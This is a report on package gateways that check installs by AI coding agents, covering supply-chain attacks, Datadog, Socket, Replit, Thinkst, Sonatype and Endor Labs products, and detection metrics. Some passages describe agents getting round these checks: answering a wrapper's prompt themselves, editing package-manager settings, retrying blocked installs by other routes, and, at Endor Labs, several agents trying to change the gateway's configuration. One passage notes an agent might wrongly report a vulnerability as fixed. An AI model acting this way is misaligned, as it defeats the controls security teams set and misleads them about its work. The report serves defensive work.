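# Package gateways for AI agents: what they check before an install, and how well they detect malicious packages

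## What happens when an agent installs a package, and where a check can stand

A package gateway is a check that can refuse a software package before a machine installs it. Packages are code published for others to reuse, and most are in public registries. In July 2026 the JavaScript registry, npm, held about 4.2 million package names, and its Python counterpart, PyPI, held about 857,000. Anyone with an email address can add to either, and neither reviews a first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). A gateway makes up for some of that openness by checking each package against lists of known malware, scanning its code, checking the age of the release, or having a language model read its contents.

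Vendors sell such checks as "package firewalls" or "dependency firewalls". *What Is a Dependency Firewall?* (Thomson, 2026), a guide from Aikido Security, which sells one, compares it to a network firewall that inspects packages instead of traffic. The idea does not depend on AI, but coding agents now install packages too, often with nobody watching. These agents are programs in which a language model writes code, runs commands and reads the results until it has finished a task.

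### From the command to running code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a JavaScript program fetch data from a website. The agent chooses axios, a library for web requests with over 100 million downloads a week, and runs `npm install axios`. A program called a package manager carries out this command. JavaScript projects usually use npm, which shares its name with the registry, and Python projects usually use pip.

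The package manager first has to turn a package name into one published version. If the command doesn't specify a version, npm takes the one the registry has tagged as the latest. A project file can also give a range, such as `^1.13.6`, which accepts any version from 1.13.6 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Similarly, according to its manual, pip chooses the newest version that satisfies the constraints. The same command can therefore fetch different code on different days.

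The package manager then repeats this step for every package that axios needs, and for every package those need in turn. Nobody asked for these transitive dependencies by name, and a single application can contain hundreds or thousands of packages.

Next the package manager downloads and unpacks the archives. A scanner can still read the files before any of their code runs. Code can first run through install scripts, which a package manager runs automatically while installing a package. According to npm's documentation, they run in the order `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall`. Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile components for the local machine. The scripts run with the privileges of the user who ran the install command, so they can read that user's source code, passwords and access tokens. Python has no exact equivalent, but a package that arrives as source code must be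 built, and the build can run the package's own code.

In July 2026, npm version 12 ended a sixteen-year practice of running dependencies' install scripts by default. It now runs them only if the project allows it, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. Otherwise, npm completes the installation without the scripts and lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. The user can then approve trusted packages with `npm approve-scripts`, which records the choice in the project's own file. The block also covers packages that have no install script but contain a build file that makes npm start compiling, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes.

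These protections cover only machines that have the new version. On 11 July, days after npm 12's release, a malicious version of the legitimate package jscrambler appeared, with a `preinstall` script that launched a credential stealer. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes this as a bypass of npm's new protections. But version 12 blocks `preinstall` scripts by default, so those at risk were presumably machines that had not upgraded, or projects that had already approved the package.

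Blocking install scripts also does not stop the rest of a package's code, which runs later, when a program imports the package or calls one of its functions. The npm package indexed-btree, an imitation of a real data-structure library, had no install script; its malicious code ran when a program used it for its advertised purpose. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes this as a likely reaction to npm 12. The package first appeared on 18 June, nine days after GitHub announced the change and about three weeks before it took effect, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

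The delay hardly matters for an agent, because it often installs a library and runs the program's tests a minute later, on the same machine and with the same access.

### How malicious code gets in

The simplest route is typosquatting, which relies on misspelled package names. Someone who wants the Python library `requests` but swaps two letters gets whatever a stranger has registered under that misspelling. Other variants use a missing letter, an extra hyphen or a Unicode character that looks like a different one.

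Language models have added another route for attackers because, when asked for code, they sometimes name plausible packages that have never existed. In slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which names models tend to invent, registers one and waits for someone to install it. Churilov gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked every package name in the answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. All five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of these were one character away from a registered package, so an invented name can be hard to tell from a misspelled one.

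Of 2,282 names that the models had invented, only 25 had a real package behind them about six months later. At least one of those had carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may be the work of researchers reserving names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The study tested models answering from memory. An agent that looks names up first would notice when one is missing, but the lookup doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

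Dependency confusion exploits the private packages that many companies keep on their own servers. If a public package has the same name as a private one, the package manager has to choose between them. When a user gives pip an additional source, pip searches all the sources without any order of priority and picks the best match by version number, so its manual calls that option unsafe for private packages. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 an attacker published dozens of npm packages that copied the internal names of several organisations. 26 of them had the version number 100.100.100, high enough to outrank any genuine release.

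In a hijacked release, the user names the right package, but the version they get is malicious. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over the npm account of the lead axios maintainer published axios 1.14.1. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that its source code was identical to that of 1.14.0, but that it had one new dependency, with a name close to that of a well-known cryptography library. The dependency's install script downloaded a program that lets an outsider control the machine. For about three hours, the agent in the example above would have installed axios 1.14.1 without making any mistake.

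A check outside the registry can be worth having because outsiders may detect a malicious release before it is removed. According to the maintainer's own account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the malicious versions were published at 00:21 UTC, outsiders first detected them at around 01:00, and they were removed at 03:15. The registry therefore kept serving them for about two hours after the first detections.

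The registry's own records also contained warning signs. Version 1.14.0 had come from the project's automated build system, with a record linking it to that system, while 1.14.1 came directly from a personal account whose email address had just changed. A signed record of where and how a release was built is called its provenance, and a gateway can refuse releases that suddenly lack one. This check would have caught the bad axios release, but it would not catch every hijack, because attackers sometimes take over the build system itself, and the record then looks normal.

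Databricks, a data and AI company, examined roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 through October 2026. Hijacked packages made up 7% of them but over 99% of the download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. The exposure figure uses monthly download snapshots, so it reflects how many people the malware could have reached more than how many it did. A release that survives for three hours presumably reaches only a small part of a popular package's monthly users. Even so, the gap is so wide that a gateway that blocks a thousand obscure fakes but misses one hijacked release of a package as popular as axios may have done little to protect its users.

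A vulnerable package contains a mistake that does harm only if an attacker finds a way to exploit it in a particular program, whereas a malicious package does harm by running as its author intended. The normal fix for a vulnerability is to install the newest release quickly, but when a package has been hijacked, the newest release is the threat. Tools for finding vulnerabilities are also a poor substitute for a gateway. The malicious dependency in the axios attack replaced its own description file with a clean copy after it had run, and UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that running `npm audit`, npm's built-in check for known security problems, would not reveal the compromise afterwards.

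### What changes when an agent does the installing

A developer who types an install command sees what they are installing. Even if they don't know the package, they may pause at an odd name or remember reading about a recent attack. When an agent runs unattended, nobody looks at the command.

The name may also come from a less reliable source, either the model's memory, with the error rates Churilov measured, or a document the agent has just read. A document can be wrong even if nobody meant harm. Thomson notes that tutorials and README files sometimes mention packages that nobody ever published, so anyone can claim those names. Documents can also contain text that somebody planted for an agent to find.

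Agents tend to work where the developer works, so malware they install can often reach source code, cloud credentials and signing keys. The jscrambler malware, for example, collected cloud credentials and the configuration files of AI coding tools. But malware aimed specifically at AI developers' credentials is still only 1% to 4% of each month's malicious packages in the Databricks data. Most of what threatens an agent is ordinary malware written to target human developers.

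### Five places for a check

The registry is the first place a check can stand. It receives every upload, and when it removes a release it protects everyone at once. It can also block names before anyone registers them. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team the Python names that all five models had invented, the team replied that its existing rules left only 41 of them open to registration. But a registry that lets anyone publish mostly has to act after a package is published.

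An intermediary registry is a server that package managers use in place of the public registry. A company points its laptops, build machines and agents at this server, which can refuse or hold back releases for all of them. This works only if those machines can't reach the public registry another way. Packages can also list dependencies hosted at an ordinary web address or in a code repository, and requests for those don't pass through a registry. Since version 12, npm has refused both kinds of dependency by default.

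A wrapper is a program on the user's own machine that runs the package manager and checks what it installs or downloads. To check an install in advance, the wrapper needs the complete list of releases that would be installed. pip has a dry-run mode that works out this list and writes it to a report. Even a dry run is not entirely safe with source packages, because pip may have to run some of a package's build code to learn its dependencies. A wrapper only checks installs that go through it, so a script that calls the package manager by its full path can bypass it.

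The package manager's own settings are free and need no extra software. Apart from the block on install scripts, the main one is the age limit, which refuses any release newer than a set number of hours or days. The personal blog blog.stephane-robert.info reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has refused releases less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026, and that npm has offered an age limit since February but keeps it off by default. These settings do not check what the code does. An agent with permission to edit project files and run commands can also change them, or approve an install script with the same command a human would use.

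The last place for a check is the program that runs the agent. It can inspect the command before it runs, then require human approval, refuse, or run the installation in a sandbox without network access or credentials. But the command may not name every package it will install. `npm install axios` names only axios, and in March the malicious code was in one of its dependencies.

### Scoring a detector

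Any check that judges packages can fail in two ways. It can let a malicious package through, or it can refuse a harmless one. Three numbers describe how often this happens:

- recall = malicious packages flagged ÷ all malicious packages
- precision = malicious packages flagged ÷ all packages flagged
- false-positive rate = harmless packages flagged ÷ all harmless packages

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 packages, 10 of them malicious, and flags 9 of the 10 along with 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall is 9/10, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is 20/990, about 2%. Its precision is only 9/29, about 31%, because 20 of the 29 packages it flagged are harmless. More than two out of three refusals therefore block a harmless package. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision falls further as malware becomes rarer among the packages checked. Accuracy, the share of all packages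 that a detector judges correctly, hides this problem. A detector that never flagged anything would have 99% accuracy here, with a recall of zero.

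## Wrappers around the install command: Datadog's Supply-Chain Firewall and Socket Firewall

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, each offer a wrapper that a developer puts in front of the ordinary install command. Both wrappers look up existing verdicts on packages rather than reading the packages' code during the install. Their recall therefore depends on how complete and fresh those verdicts are, and on how the wrapper handles releases that have none yet.

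### How Datadog's tool checks an install

Datadog released Supply-Chain Firewall in December 2024 as an open-source program called `scfw`. A developer types `scfw run npm install react` instead of `npm install react`.

The wrapper first identifies every package the command would install, with its exact version. Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall* (documentation for version 3.1.0, June 2026) lists pip 22.2 as the oldest supported version of pip. That version introduced pip's dry-run mode, so the wrapper presumably uses that mode. If so, some of a source package's build code may run before the wrapper has checked anything.

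Next, the wrapper looks up each release in four places:

- Datadog's own public dataset of malicious packages
- OSV.dev, a public database of advisories about malware and about vulnerabilities
- the registry's metadata, which show whether the release is very new
- any list of findings that the user has written

Each finding is either critical or a warning. A critical finding generally means that one of the sources lists the release as malware. The wrapper then doesn't run the command, even if only one release among several hundred is bad. A warning usually means a known vulnerability or a very recent publication date. The wrapper prints the warnings and the prompt "Proceed with installation? (y/N)", and runs the command only if the answer is yes. If there are no findings, the install goes ahead.

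Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Supply-Chain Firewall* (2024) gives an example of each outcome. An attempt to install urllib3 2.2.1, a Python library with a known vulnerability, leads to the prompt. An attempt to install the npm package passports-js is blocked, with one finding from Datadog's researchers and one from OSV.dev. The blocked version is 0.0.1-security, the number npm gives to the empty placeholder it leaves after removing a malicious package, so the wrapper was blocking something already harmless. That's fine for a demonstration, but it also shows that malware lists are most reliable for packages the registry has already dealt with.

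### When nobody is there to answer

Datadog also publishes a version of the tool for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds and tests automatically, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. According to Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall GitHub Action*, warnings block the install by default in non-interactive environments. The step then fails with an error code, which an agent would also notice. The default minimum age for a release is 24 hours.

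This is the safer default for an unattended agent, but it can be a nuisance. Any vulnerability advisory triggers a warning, even one of low severity, and many ordinary packages have one. Updating may not help right away, because a fixed version released that morning triggers a warning for its age. A team can set the action's `on-warning` option to `ALLOW`, but that applies to all warnings. The team would also lose the check on very new releases, which is the only default check that can stop malware nobody has listed yet.

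An agent's session also may not count as non-interactive, because some agent programs give the model a terminal that appears interactive to other software. The wrapper may then print its question and wait, and the model can answer `y` itself. Datadog's `--block-on-warning` and `--allow-on-warning` options set the answer in advance, and `--block-on-warning` is the safer choice for agents.

### Who fills the malware lists

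Datadog wants the wrapper to block every install of a package that its data sources list as malicious. The protection this gives depends on who adds packages to those sources and how soon.

Datadog fills its own dataset by continuously monitoring npm and PyPI. In *GuardDog*, Kretz and Obregoso (2025) describe this work as a way of giving back to the open-source community. Datadog's scanner, also called GuardDog, had the best balance of precision and recall among the tools that read code without running it in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026).

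The malware entries in OSV.dev come from a public list called Malicious Packages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, started the list in 2023 with over 15,000 reports. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains that the reports use the OSV format, which was originally for describing vulnerabilities, so existing tools can read them. Anyone can submit a report, and organisations can submit them in bulk. OpenSSF also offers to automatically collect detections from organisations that regularly produce good ones with few false positives.

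The contributors copy a lot from one another. GitHub publishes its own npm malware advisories, which flow into the OpenSSF list. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, when it began importing that list into its advisory database, more than half of the new npm reports each month were its own. Datadog also contributes findings, so a wrapper that checks both Datadog's dataset and OSV.dev has fewer independent sources than it appears to. In the passports-js example, the second finding may have been a copy of the first.

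Many reports also reach users before anyone has read them. GitHub automatically publishes the malware advisories it imports, because a review that takes days would give attackers that long to steal credentials. If one import would create more advisories than a set limit, the importer publishes none of them and alerts the staff. GitHub can also reverse any batch as a whole. These measures limit the damage from many false reports at once, but they would not stop a single false report about a popular package.

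False reports did reach the OpenSSF list in May 2026. Amazon Inspector, an AWS security scanner that contributes to the list, wrongly reported version 0.136.3 of FastAPI, a popular Python framework for web services, as malware. The reason given in OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) is that the release added an undocumented optional dependency called fastar, whose owner would be able to run code on a very large number of machines. The suspicion had some basis, because the axios attack two months earlier had also involved one unfamiliar new dependency.

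According to the record's timestamps, OSV imported the report at 05:52 UTC on 26 May and withdrew it at 13:04, a little over seven hours later. It was one of 157 reports withdrawn that day, according to Plushcap's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*, a summary of a post by Socket. The developer news site daily.dev attributes the false positives to an automatic feed that had been adding Amazon's detections to the list without human validation since October 2025. Several of the other packages in the withdrawn reports were tools for AI agents. During those seven hours, Datadog's wrapper would presumably have treated the FastAPI release as critical and blocked it without prompting the user.

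Lists also have gaps. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) presents a detector that found 219 malicious PyPI packages absent from both OSV and the database of Snyk, a security company. The packages were downloaded 39,420 times in three months, though download counts include automated copying, so the number of people affected was probably much smaller. The packages were available long enough to collect three months of downloads, but a check on a release's age would have stopped warning about each version after its first day.

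Nobody can calculate the recall of such a list, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the registry holds. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) makes this point about its own OSV data and adds that no research had yet validated that database. The 219 packages show that recall was below 100% when the researchers looked, but not how far below.

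### How Socket filters downloads

Socket's wrapper, `sfw`, doesn't draw up a list of releases in advance. It filters the network traffic between the package manager and the registry.

When a developer runs `sfw npm install lodash`, the wrapper starts a proxy, a program that passes network requests on to their destination, and routes npm's requests through it. Package managers use encrypted connections, so the wrapper also generates a certificate that lets the proxy read the requests. Socket's *Enterprise Wrapper Mode* describes this setup and the cleanup afterwards as automatic. When npm requests a package, the proxy takes the name, version and registry from the request and looks them up through Socket's online service. According to Socket, the proxy then either lets the request continue to the registry or refuses it with an error message.

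The proxy needs no special handling for transitive dependencies, because npm has to download them too. In the axios attack, `npm install axios` would have produced one request for axios and another for the malicious dependency, and the proxy could have refused the second. The proxy also needs no dry run, so build code in a package it refuses never runs. However, it can refuse a package partway through an install, after other packages have already been downloaded.

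Socket scans packages with AI, and human reviewers then check the verdicts. How the free version handles a release depends on how far the release has got in that process, and users can't change the rules. In *Introducing Socket Firewall Enterprise*, Farias and Bustad (2025) announced a paid version that lets each organisation set its own rules.

| State of the release | Free version | Enterprise version |
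|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers have confirmed malware | Refuses the download | Follows the organisation's policy |
| Only the AI scan has flagged it | Shows a warning and allows the download | Follows the policy, which can refuse it |
| Socket has not scanned it | Allows the download | Follows the policy, which can refuse it |

The free version also has no way to exempt a package. If Socket's reviewers wrongly confirm a package as malicious, a user who needs it has to install it without the wrapper. The enterprise version allows exemptions.

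Socket also sells Registry Firewall, a server that an organisation runs centrally. Socket's *Configuration Reference* lists two settings for when the server has no verdict. One covers failures, such as an outage of Socket's service. The other covers releases that the service doesn't recognise because they are too new or private. Both settings allow the package with a warning by default, and an administrator can change either to a block. Having two settings lets a company keep working through an outage but refuse packages that nobody has scanned.

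Socket's enterprise wrapper blocks requests to unrecognized hosts unless the administrator chooses otherwise, according to its *Enterprise Configuration*. So by default, Socket's paid products can block an unknown server but still allow an unknown release from npm.

### Releases nobody has judged yet

Every malicious release is unknown when it is published, and it can't be added to a list of malicious packages until a scan flags it. A gateway that allows unknown releases therefore gives no protection in the first minutes or hours after publication, which may be most of the time that a hijacked release of a popular package is available.

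The axios attack shows roughly how large this gap can be. The malicious versions were on npm for 174 minutes, and outsiders first detected them after about 39 minutes. If installs were spread evenly over that period and a malware list included the versions as soon as anyone detected them, a gateway using the list would have blocked about 78% of the installs (135 of the 174 minutes). If the gateway blocked only after human confirmation, and reviewers needed another hour, the share would fall to 43%. These response times are assumed, not measurements of either product, but they show how much an hour matters when the registry removes the malware within three hours. Thomson likewise writes that the value of a malware list depends heavily on how quickly it is updated.

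A gateway that refused every unscanned release would have closed this gap. But it would also have blocked every private package that Socket can't see, and every harmless new release until Socket had scanned it. The longer a scan takes, the more annoying that wait would be. The policy also wouldn't stop malware that the scan misses, because the release would no longer count as unscanned.

Datadog's tool warns about very new releases whether or not anybody has scanned them, so with its current defaults an unattended install of the bad axios version would have failed from the first minute. This works well against a hijack that lasts three hours. It helps much less against a slopsquatted name that an attacker registered months ago and that no list includes, because the tool has no findings for the package and lets the install proceed without a warning.

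Verdicts often arrive late, so it helps to have a record of what each machine installed. Socket's enterprise version records which machine attempted each download, so a security team can search for a release that later turns out to be malicious. Datadog's wrapper can keep a similar log, and its `scfw audit` command checks installed packages against the same sources it uses before an install. The log may be more dependable than the audit. Malware that rewrites its own description file, as in the axios attack, could mislead a tool that inspects the installed files, but a log entry made at install time would still have the original name and version.

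### Why a warning does little for an agent

When the AI scan flags a package, Socket's free version shows a warning and continues the download without asking for confirmation. With an older version of npm, the package's install script can run seconds later. An agent usually gets a command's output only after the command has finished, so even one that would heed the warning may not see it until the malware has copied the user's credentials. A developer has much the same problem, but can disconnect the machine and change the passwords.

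npm 12 improves matters slightly. Since it doesn't run install scripts by default, there is a moment between the install and the first time a program imports the package, and an agent that reads the output carefully could remove the package then. Whether agents do this reliably is another question. A few lines of warning in a long installation log are easy for a model to pass over, especially when the command has reported success.

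In Socket's server version, the warning may never reach the agent, because it goes to the server's decision logs and any monitoring system the company has connected. The server can mark its response to show that a release is unscanned, but that option is off by default, and a package manager might well ignore the mark.

Thomson recommends that AI agents work under the same dependency policies as human developers. That is sensible for blocks, but warnings rely on a person's judgement, and no one is there to read them when an agent runs the install. A company that lets its developers decide whether to proceed after a warning needs another rule for agents. The realistic options are to refuse the install or to hold it until a person has reviewed it.

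An agent trying to finish a task may mistake a blocked install for a technical fault if it sees only an error code, and look for another way to get the package. Endor Labs, another security vendor, had a similar problem when it introduced its own package firewall internally. Many of the installs came from coding agents, and the error messages did little to explain why a package was refused, according to a summary by Plushcap. An engineer at Webflow, which makes website-building software, described adding hints for agents so that they don't simply try to work around a block. The engineer reported "a lot of success" but gave no numbers, and the quote comes from a case study that Socket published to promote its product.

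### Replit's platform-wide firewall

Replit runs an online service where people build apps, often by describing them to its coding agent. Many of its users are not programmers and would never install a wrapper, so Replit put the check into the platform's network. Every `npm install` or `pip install`, whether a person or the agent runs it, passes through a filter that uses Socket's data. Replit says the filter is on by default for every user and has no settings.

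The lack of settings is an advantage with agents, because an agent that can change a package manager's settings still can't switch off a filter in the network outside. Users also don't have to remember to type a prefix before the install command.

When Replit's filter blocks a package, the agent receives the same explanation as the user. If the agent tried to install `reqeusts`, it can correct the name and install `requests`. In other cases it can suggest a safe alternative or leave the decision to the user. This is much more useful than a bare error because it gives the agent a legitimate way to continue. The agent could still choose the wrong correction, since a model that invented one package name could invent another, but the new request would have to pass the same filter.

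Replit's filter also blocks versions of legitimate packages with known vulnerabilities. Replit's reason is that a model may recommend a version whose vulnerability was discovered after the model's training data ended. The documentation gives an example in which the filter refuses form-data, a legitimate npm package, because of a known vulnerability. It describes how the filter handles clean and malicious packages, but not how it handles releases that Socket hasn't scanned, which could include one published ten minutes ago.

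### What the wrappers don't cover

Datadog's tool supports three package managers: npm, pip and Poetry, another installer for Python. It inspects only certain commands for each and always lets the others run. With npm it inspects only `install` and its aliases, which would exclude `npm ci`, the command build servers usually use to install the exact versions a project has recorded. Socket's free version covers more package managers, including yarn and pnpm for JavaScript, uv for Python and cargo for Rust, and the enterprise version adds Go, Java, Ruby and .NET. Replit lists npm, yarn, pnpm, pip and Go modules.

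If the package manager is too old, Datadog's wrapper by default blocks the commands it would normally inspect. In some cases, it still runs a command without checking it. Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall unverified package manager command* describes a rule that alerts a security team when this happens.

Agents can also easily bypass a wrapper by accident. Both companies suggest shell aliases that make `npm` run the wrapper, so developers don't have to type the prefix. But the bash shell by default expands aliases only in interactive sessions, so an agent that runs each command in a fresh, non-interactive shell may call the real npm. Datadog's GitHub Action avoids this by placing small wrapper scripts ahead of the real programs on the system's search path. Even then, activating a Python virtual environment, which is a separate set of packages for one project, puts that environment's own pip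 ahead of the wrapper. Agents often create such environments, and Datadog advises typing the `scfw run` prefix inside them.

Socket's wrapper can miss cached packages. When npm installs a package from its cache of earlier downloads, it makes no network request that the proxy could block. A machine that downloaded the malicious axios release during the attack could have reinstalled it from the cache the next day, when the release was widely known to be malicious. Socket recommends clearing the cache before relying on the wrapper. Datadog's tool checks the list of releases rather than the traffic, so caching should not affect it. In its launch demonstration, pip takes most of the packages from its cache after the wrapper has checked them.

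Socket's free version works only with public registries, so companies can't use it for their private packages. The enterprise version can filter private registries if an administrator adds them to its configuration, though the service may not have scanned the packages in them.

Socket's products depend on an online service. The free wrapper doesn't work without a connection to it. The server version keeps working when the service is down, but by default it allows every package unchecked, with a warning.

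### The vendors' own figures

There seem to be no independent tests of how much malware these three products block or how much they slow down an install. The available figures come from their vendors or customers.

Socket advertises "10,000+" attacks blocked every week. Replit's filter, which uses Socket's data, has blocked around 8,000 packages a day since its release, according to Plushcap's summary of Replit's announcement. That is about 56,000 a week, over five times Socket's figure, so the two companies are presumably counting different things. Replit's total appears to include vulnerable versions of legitimate packages, and it may increase each time an agent retries a blocked install. Webflow's infrastructure security manager credits Socket with stopping "hundreds of packages" during a waiting period for new releases, but a waiting period stops every new release, and most of those were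 probably harmless.

These numbers can't be used to calculate recall or precision, because the companies don't count the malicious packages that got through or the harmless ones that the filter blocked. Replit promises "no perceptible difference" in speed for clean packages. Socket's free version measures the delay it adds and reports it to the company, but the documentation gives no figure. A proper test would request new releases through each product from the minute they are published, record when each product starts to block them, and compare the results with which releases later prove to be malware.

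## Intermediary registries: Thinkst's Package Proxy and Sonatype's Repository Firewall

An agent can bypass a wrapper by accident if it calls the real npm, whereas an intermediary registry works with the real npm. Every package manager has a setting for the address of its package index, normally the public registry. If an organisation changes this setting to point to its own server, every ordinary install begins with a request to that server, whichever shell or script started it.

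Thinkst, a security company, and Sonatype, which runs the main public registry for Java packages, have both built servers on this principle. Thinkst's is a free program that applies a few simple rules, while Sonatype's is a commercial product that relies on the company's own ratings of new releases.

### What the server can refuse

An intermediary registry can act both when the package manager requests the list of versions and when it downloads the chosen one. The registry can omit versions from the list, return a 404 error as if the package did not exist, or block the download. It can do the same for transitive dependencies.

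The server has to block downloads as well as filter the list. Many projects have a lock file, which records the exact versions chosen earlier, and a package manager installing from one might not request the list. The server can block a download only if the download goes through it. npm's metadata contain a full download address for each file, so the gateway in StepSecurity's *Policy* has a setting that rewrites those addresses to point to the gateway instead of npm.

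An intermediary registry requires no extra software on the client. Thinkst chose this design because it could change one setting on all its machines in the background, whereas a wrapper would have been another program to maintain on each. The server also applies the same rules to every machine, regardless of the machine's package manager version. As an example of a client's limits, Thinkst says pip's age limit accepts only a fixed date, not "the last week". That was already out of date for the newest pip, because version 26.1 added relative limits in April 2026, as the developer Simon Willison notes. It still holds for machines with older versions.

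### The checks in Package Proxy

Thinkst released its server, Package Proxy, in June 2026. It runs on Cloudflare's cloud platform and handles requests from npm, pip, uv and cargo. Thinkst's *Introducing Package Proxy* describes other checks the company wanted to include, such as comparing each release with the previous one and scanning its code for backdoors. But a code scan takes minutes to hours, which is too long to delay an install, so Package Proxy uses only facts it can look up quickly.

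Thinkst's Package Proxy refuses any release less than 10 days old and any package on an administrator's block list. For npm and PyPI, it also checks how the release reached the registry. If a package's earlier releases came from an automated build system but somebody uploaded the new one directly, as in the axios hijack, the proxy refuses the new release.

An age limit alone would have let the malicious axios version through after ten days if nobody had reported it by then, but the upload-method check would have kept blocking it. The check can't help with packages whose maintainers have always uploaded by hand, because there is no change in method to detect. It can also block a legitimate release, such as when a project's build system is down and a maintainer uploads an urgent fix directly. That block doesn't expire, so an administrator has to add the version to the allow list.

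Thinkst reports that recent attacks on TanStack and Bitwarden packages did not affect it. It credits the age limit in both cases but the upload-method check only for Bitwarden, which suggests that the malicious TanStack releases were uploaded by the project's usual method. Thinkst doesn't say how many harmless releases the age limit delayed.

A ten-day wait would delay security fixes, so by default the proxy lets `npm audit` access the newest releases. For PyPI and cargo, an administrator has to add the exact version to the allow list. The npm exception weakens the age limit. After an install, npm often prints a suggestion to run `npm audit fix`, and an agent may well do so. If an attacker has just hijacked one of the packages that need fixing, the agent could get the hijacked release on the day it comes out.

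In the released program, the allow list only exempts packages from the other rules. Thinkst's staff use a stricter version that refuses every npm package not on the list, and developers have to request additions.

### How Sonatype quarantines a release

Sonatype's Repository Firewall works with a repository manager, a server where many companies already keep copies of the packages they use. It used to require a repository manager made by Sonatype or its rival JFrog, but in May 2026 Sonatype extended it to any repository (Sonatype, 2026).

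When someone requests a release that the repository doesn't yet hold, the firewall checks the release against the organisation's policies. If the release violates a policy that is set to block, the firewall quarantines it. The release stays unavailable, and the requester gets a warning message.

The most important of these policies uses a rating that Sonatype gives each release. Sonatype said in 2021 that its automated system examines every newly published npm package for more than five dozen signals, including the package's age, the author's history and the code itself. The system also looks for behaviour unusual for the project, according to Sonatype's *The magic behind over 101,000 malicious packages discovered and blocked*. The algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much each signal counts.

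A release rated "Pending" or "Suspicious" stays in quarantine until Sonatype's researchers investigate it and change the rating to "Normal" or "Malicious". Sonatype's *Reach full protection from day-zero attacks by performing these five checks* also recommends turning on a policy that blocks dependency confusion.

If the researchers clear a release, the firewall can lift the quarantine automatically. This is on by default for releases quarantined because of their integrity rating, and administrators can extend it to other reasons, such as licences and vulnerabilities. Sonatype's *Automatic Quarantine Release* says in one place that the firewall rechecks quarantined releases nightly and in another that it does so hourly. Either is a long wait for an agent in the middle of a task. The firewall rechecks only releases quarantined in the last 14 days, on the reasoning that developers have probably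 found something else by then.

A reviewer at the company can let a release out sooner by waiving the violation. According to Sonatype's *Waivers with Firewall*, a waiver can apply to one repository or the whole organisation, and to one component or every component with the same violation. A waiver means the company accepts the risk, but it doesn't change Sonatype's rating.

Some releases are so new that Sonatype's service doesn't recognise them. Sonatype says this lasts less than five minutes and recommends blocking unknown npm and PyPI releases until then. JFrog tells customers of its equivalent product, Curation, to expect an analysis within two to three hours, and up to four. Customers can set each Curation policy to block such packages in the meantime or skip them. The axios malware was available for about three hours, so skipping could have left a customer unprotected for most of the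 attack.

Sonatype's *Managing the Quarantine* explains that if the server that holds the policies is down, the firewall quarantines every new component requested. In the same situation, Socket's server lets packages through with a warning by default. Sonatype's choice is safer, but an outage will stop any agent that needs a new component.

The firewall does not block packages that are already in the company's repository, so that existing builds keep working. If a malicious release got in before Sonatype flagged it, the firewall would report the violation but presumably keep serving the file. JFrog's *Manage Waivers* describes a JFrog setting that applies policies to stored copies as well.

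### When the newest release is withheld

Sonatype's firewall has an optional feature for npm and PyPI that removes versions it would quarantine from the list of available versions. Suppose it would quarantine version 2.3.9 of a package, released a few minutes ago. A developer or agent who requests the package without naming a version would normally get 2.3.9, and the install would fail. With the feature on, the package manager installs 2.3.8 instead, as in an example from Sonatype.

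A request for exactly 2.3.9 still fails, and npm's error, "No matching version found", does not mention a quarantine. Sonatype's *Policy Compliant Component Selection Filter Component versions* adds that the hidden versions don't appear in the firewall's dashboard because the repository never fetched them. To waive the violation, someone first has to request the file directly so that it is quarantined.

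JFrog's Curation makes the same kind of substitution, and does so by default for npm. According to JFrog's *Compliant Version Selection*, developers aren't told that they received a different version, although the audit log records both versions.

This is usually what an agent needs, since most tasks work just as well with last week's version. It can cause a problem when the agent is installing a fix. If 2.3.9 repairs a vulnerability in 2.3.8 and the agent asks for the latest version, the command succeeds but the vulnerable version stays. The agent may then report the problem as solved unless it checks which version npm installed.

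### What broke at Endor Labs

Endor Labs put its gateway, Package Firewall, on its own employees' machines before the public release. *Customer Zero* (Powley, 2026) describes the results. Powley works on the company's security team, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, but it reports several problems.

The gateway refused known malware and any release less than 24 hours old. Even this short limit affected about 135 requests a day, roughly one per developer, and at first many installs failed. Most installs came from agents' sessions. Others started without a person or agent, because editor extensions and the tools that agents connect to often update themselves.

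In over 99% of installs that involved the latest version, the package manager had chosen that version without anyone asking for it. Endor Labs therefore began removing blocked versions from the list of versions, as Sonatype does, and failed installs of Python and JavaScript packages almost disappeared. If the 99% figure applies to the 135 daily events, only about one request a day was for a specific new release.

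The company now explains the remaining blocks to the user in Slack, a workplace chat program. But an agent still sees only a 403 ("forbidden") error unless someone passes the message on.

After being blocked, several agents tried to get around the gateway's configuration. Endor Labs says another of its products detected and stopped them. Blocking direct connections to the public registries would defeat such attempts, but Endor Labs instead watches for machines whose settings have changed. It also plans to look for installs that bypassed the gateway by comparing the gateway's logs with records of the programs each machine runs.

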